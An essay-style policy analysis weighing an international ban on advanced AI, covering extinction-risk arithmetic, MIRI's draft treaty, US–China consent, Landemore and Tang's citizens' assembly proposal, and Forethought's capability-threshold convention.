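A long ban would delay whatever good advanced AI could do. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much the ban would lower the chance of human extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent one in ten of those deaths, a ten-year ban would allow 60 million deaths that AI would have prevented. With 8.2 billion people alive, the ban would save more lives than that if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

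Scher and colleagues write that many experts put that chance at around 10%. At that figure, a ban is worthwhile even if it removes only a tenth of the danger. By the same arithmetic, someone who puts the whole danger at 0.1% should oppose the ban. The calculation leaves out ordinary prosperity and future generations, whose loss would make extinction much worse.

Both designs would keep some of AI's benefits. The consortium would leave narrow AI alone, so hospitals could keep improving programs that read scans. MIRI's draft would keep today's models running and encourage research on medicine and materials. Both would still give up real benefits, because general models have become useful in science through their breadth. The loss would also be uneven, because rich countries would give up further gains while poor ones might give up their first good chance to catch up. Neither plan offers poor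 countries much more than a share of whatever the permitted research discovers.

### If a major power refuses

A ban without China or the United States would not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped without binding anyone else, the next country would probably take a couple of years to catch up. Scher and colleagues expect most governments to follow if the two leaders join, because they want chips and protection. This seems right for countries that depend on imported chips, but China is building its own chip industry, so cutting off its supply would hurt it less each year.

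*Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, also on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acknowledges that some governments might be reckless enough to go ahead. It expresses hope that leaders who understood the danger would stop, and calls for strict enforcement against those who did not. But enforcing a ban against a nuclear power could itself cause a catastrophe. The United States and China therefore have to consent to a ban, and neither government has done so.

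Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, are more hopeful about consent in their essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). They describe a race between companies inside a race between countries. American companies say that they can't slow down because China would win, so ending the race between countries would remove their excuse. Landemore and Tang compare both races to a stag hunt, in which several hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, while each could catch a hare alone. Every hunter prefers the stag and settles for a hare only after losing faith in the others. On this view, countries need assurance that others will cooperate more than they need a world authority with the power to punish.

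In the two-state game described earlier, the race becomes a stag hunt only when the chance that a hasty winner causes disaster is above 40%. Landemore's argument therefore applies to governments that are already very worried about such a disaster, and the American and Chinese governments do not act as if they are.

Landemore argues that assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September to admit outside evaluators, but these evaluators cannot reassure a rival government, because the companies hire them and define the risk thresholds they use. Landemore and Tang propose a global citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments. A global citizens' assembly on climate change took place in 2021. A lottery chose 100 people from around the world, who deliberated online and sent their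 conclusions to the UN climate summit in Glasgow. The negotiators there were free to ignore them.

An assembly drawn from a cross-section of humanity could be useful for deciding how much risk is acceptable. Experts can estimate that a training run has a 1% chance of disaster, but they have no special authority to decide whether everyone else should accept that risk. The Chinese government might also accept a limit set by such an assembly more readily than one set in California. However, the assembly would need experts to explain the evidence, and choosing them would raise similar disputes about whom to trust. It also could not inspect data centres, and its disapproval would not deter a government that planned to cheat.

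MacAskill suggests putting off the decision until the danger is clearer. In Forethought's *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, governments agree in advance on thresholds of AI capability. When a model crosses one, the United States pauses frontier development for a month and invites other countries to draft treaties on the problems that rapid progress would bring. A government that shares LeCun's doubts could sign today and expect to give up almost nothing, because it expects no model to cross a threshold. The United States could also pause without losing its lead over China, which is longer than a month.

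MIRI's researchers would object that the warning would come too late. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and by the time tests show that one has crossed the threshold, someone could already steal it or use it to build its successor. Forethought itself doubts that the enforcement and technical details would work in practice. It is also unclear who would declare that a model had crossed the threshold, since the company that built it would lose a month by admitting it.

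A month is very little time to write a treaty. Fifty countries took two months to finish the UN Charter in San Francisco in 1945, working from a draft that the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China had prepared the year before. A convention on AI would therefore have to begin with most of its text already written, including limits, inspection rules and the order in which countries stop. MIRI's fifteen articles could serve as a first draft, even for governments that think a ban is premature today.
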